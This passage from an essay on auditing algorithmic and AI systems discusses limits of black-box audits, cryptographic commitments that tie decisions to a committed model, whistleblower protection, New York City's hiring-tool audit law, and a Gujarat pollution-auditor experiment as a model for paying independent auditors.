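Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently, and design documents may help her decide where to look. A company can also show an auditor a better-behaved model than the one it uses on the public.

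Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose a defence against this last trick in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before using a model, the institution publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model without revealing it. For each decision, it can then supply a mathematical proof that the committed model produced the result from the person's record. CK could have used such a proof to learn whether Dun & Bradstreet's two results came from the same procedure, without seeing any trade secret. The proof would not show that the procedure was fair, and producing one for a very large model can take a lot of computation.

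Data protection authorities already have the legal power to demand all the information they need from a company. Katyal doubts that American lawmakers will act quickly enough and looks to private industry instead, suggesting codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection seems the most promising of these, because employees know about faults that an outsider would need years to find, and voluntary codes leave the company to judge itself.

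An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Because employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

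The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

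A regulator could organise audits of classifiers in the same way, though fairness is harder to measure than smoke. The AI Omnibus takes a step towards this by letting the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises and recover its costs from companies that break the rules.
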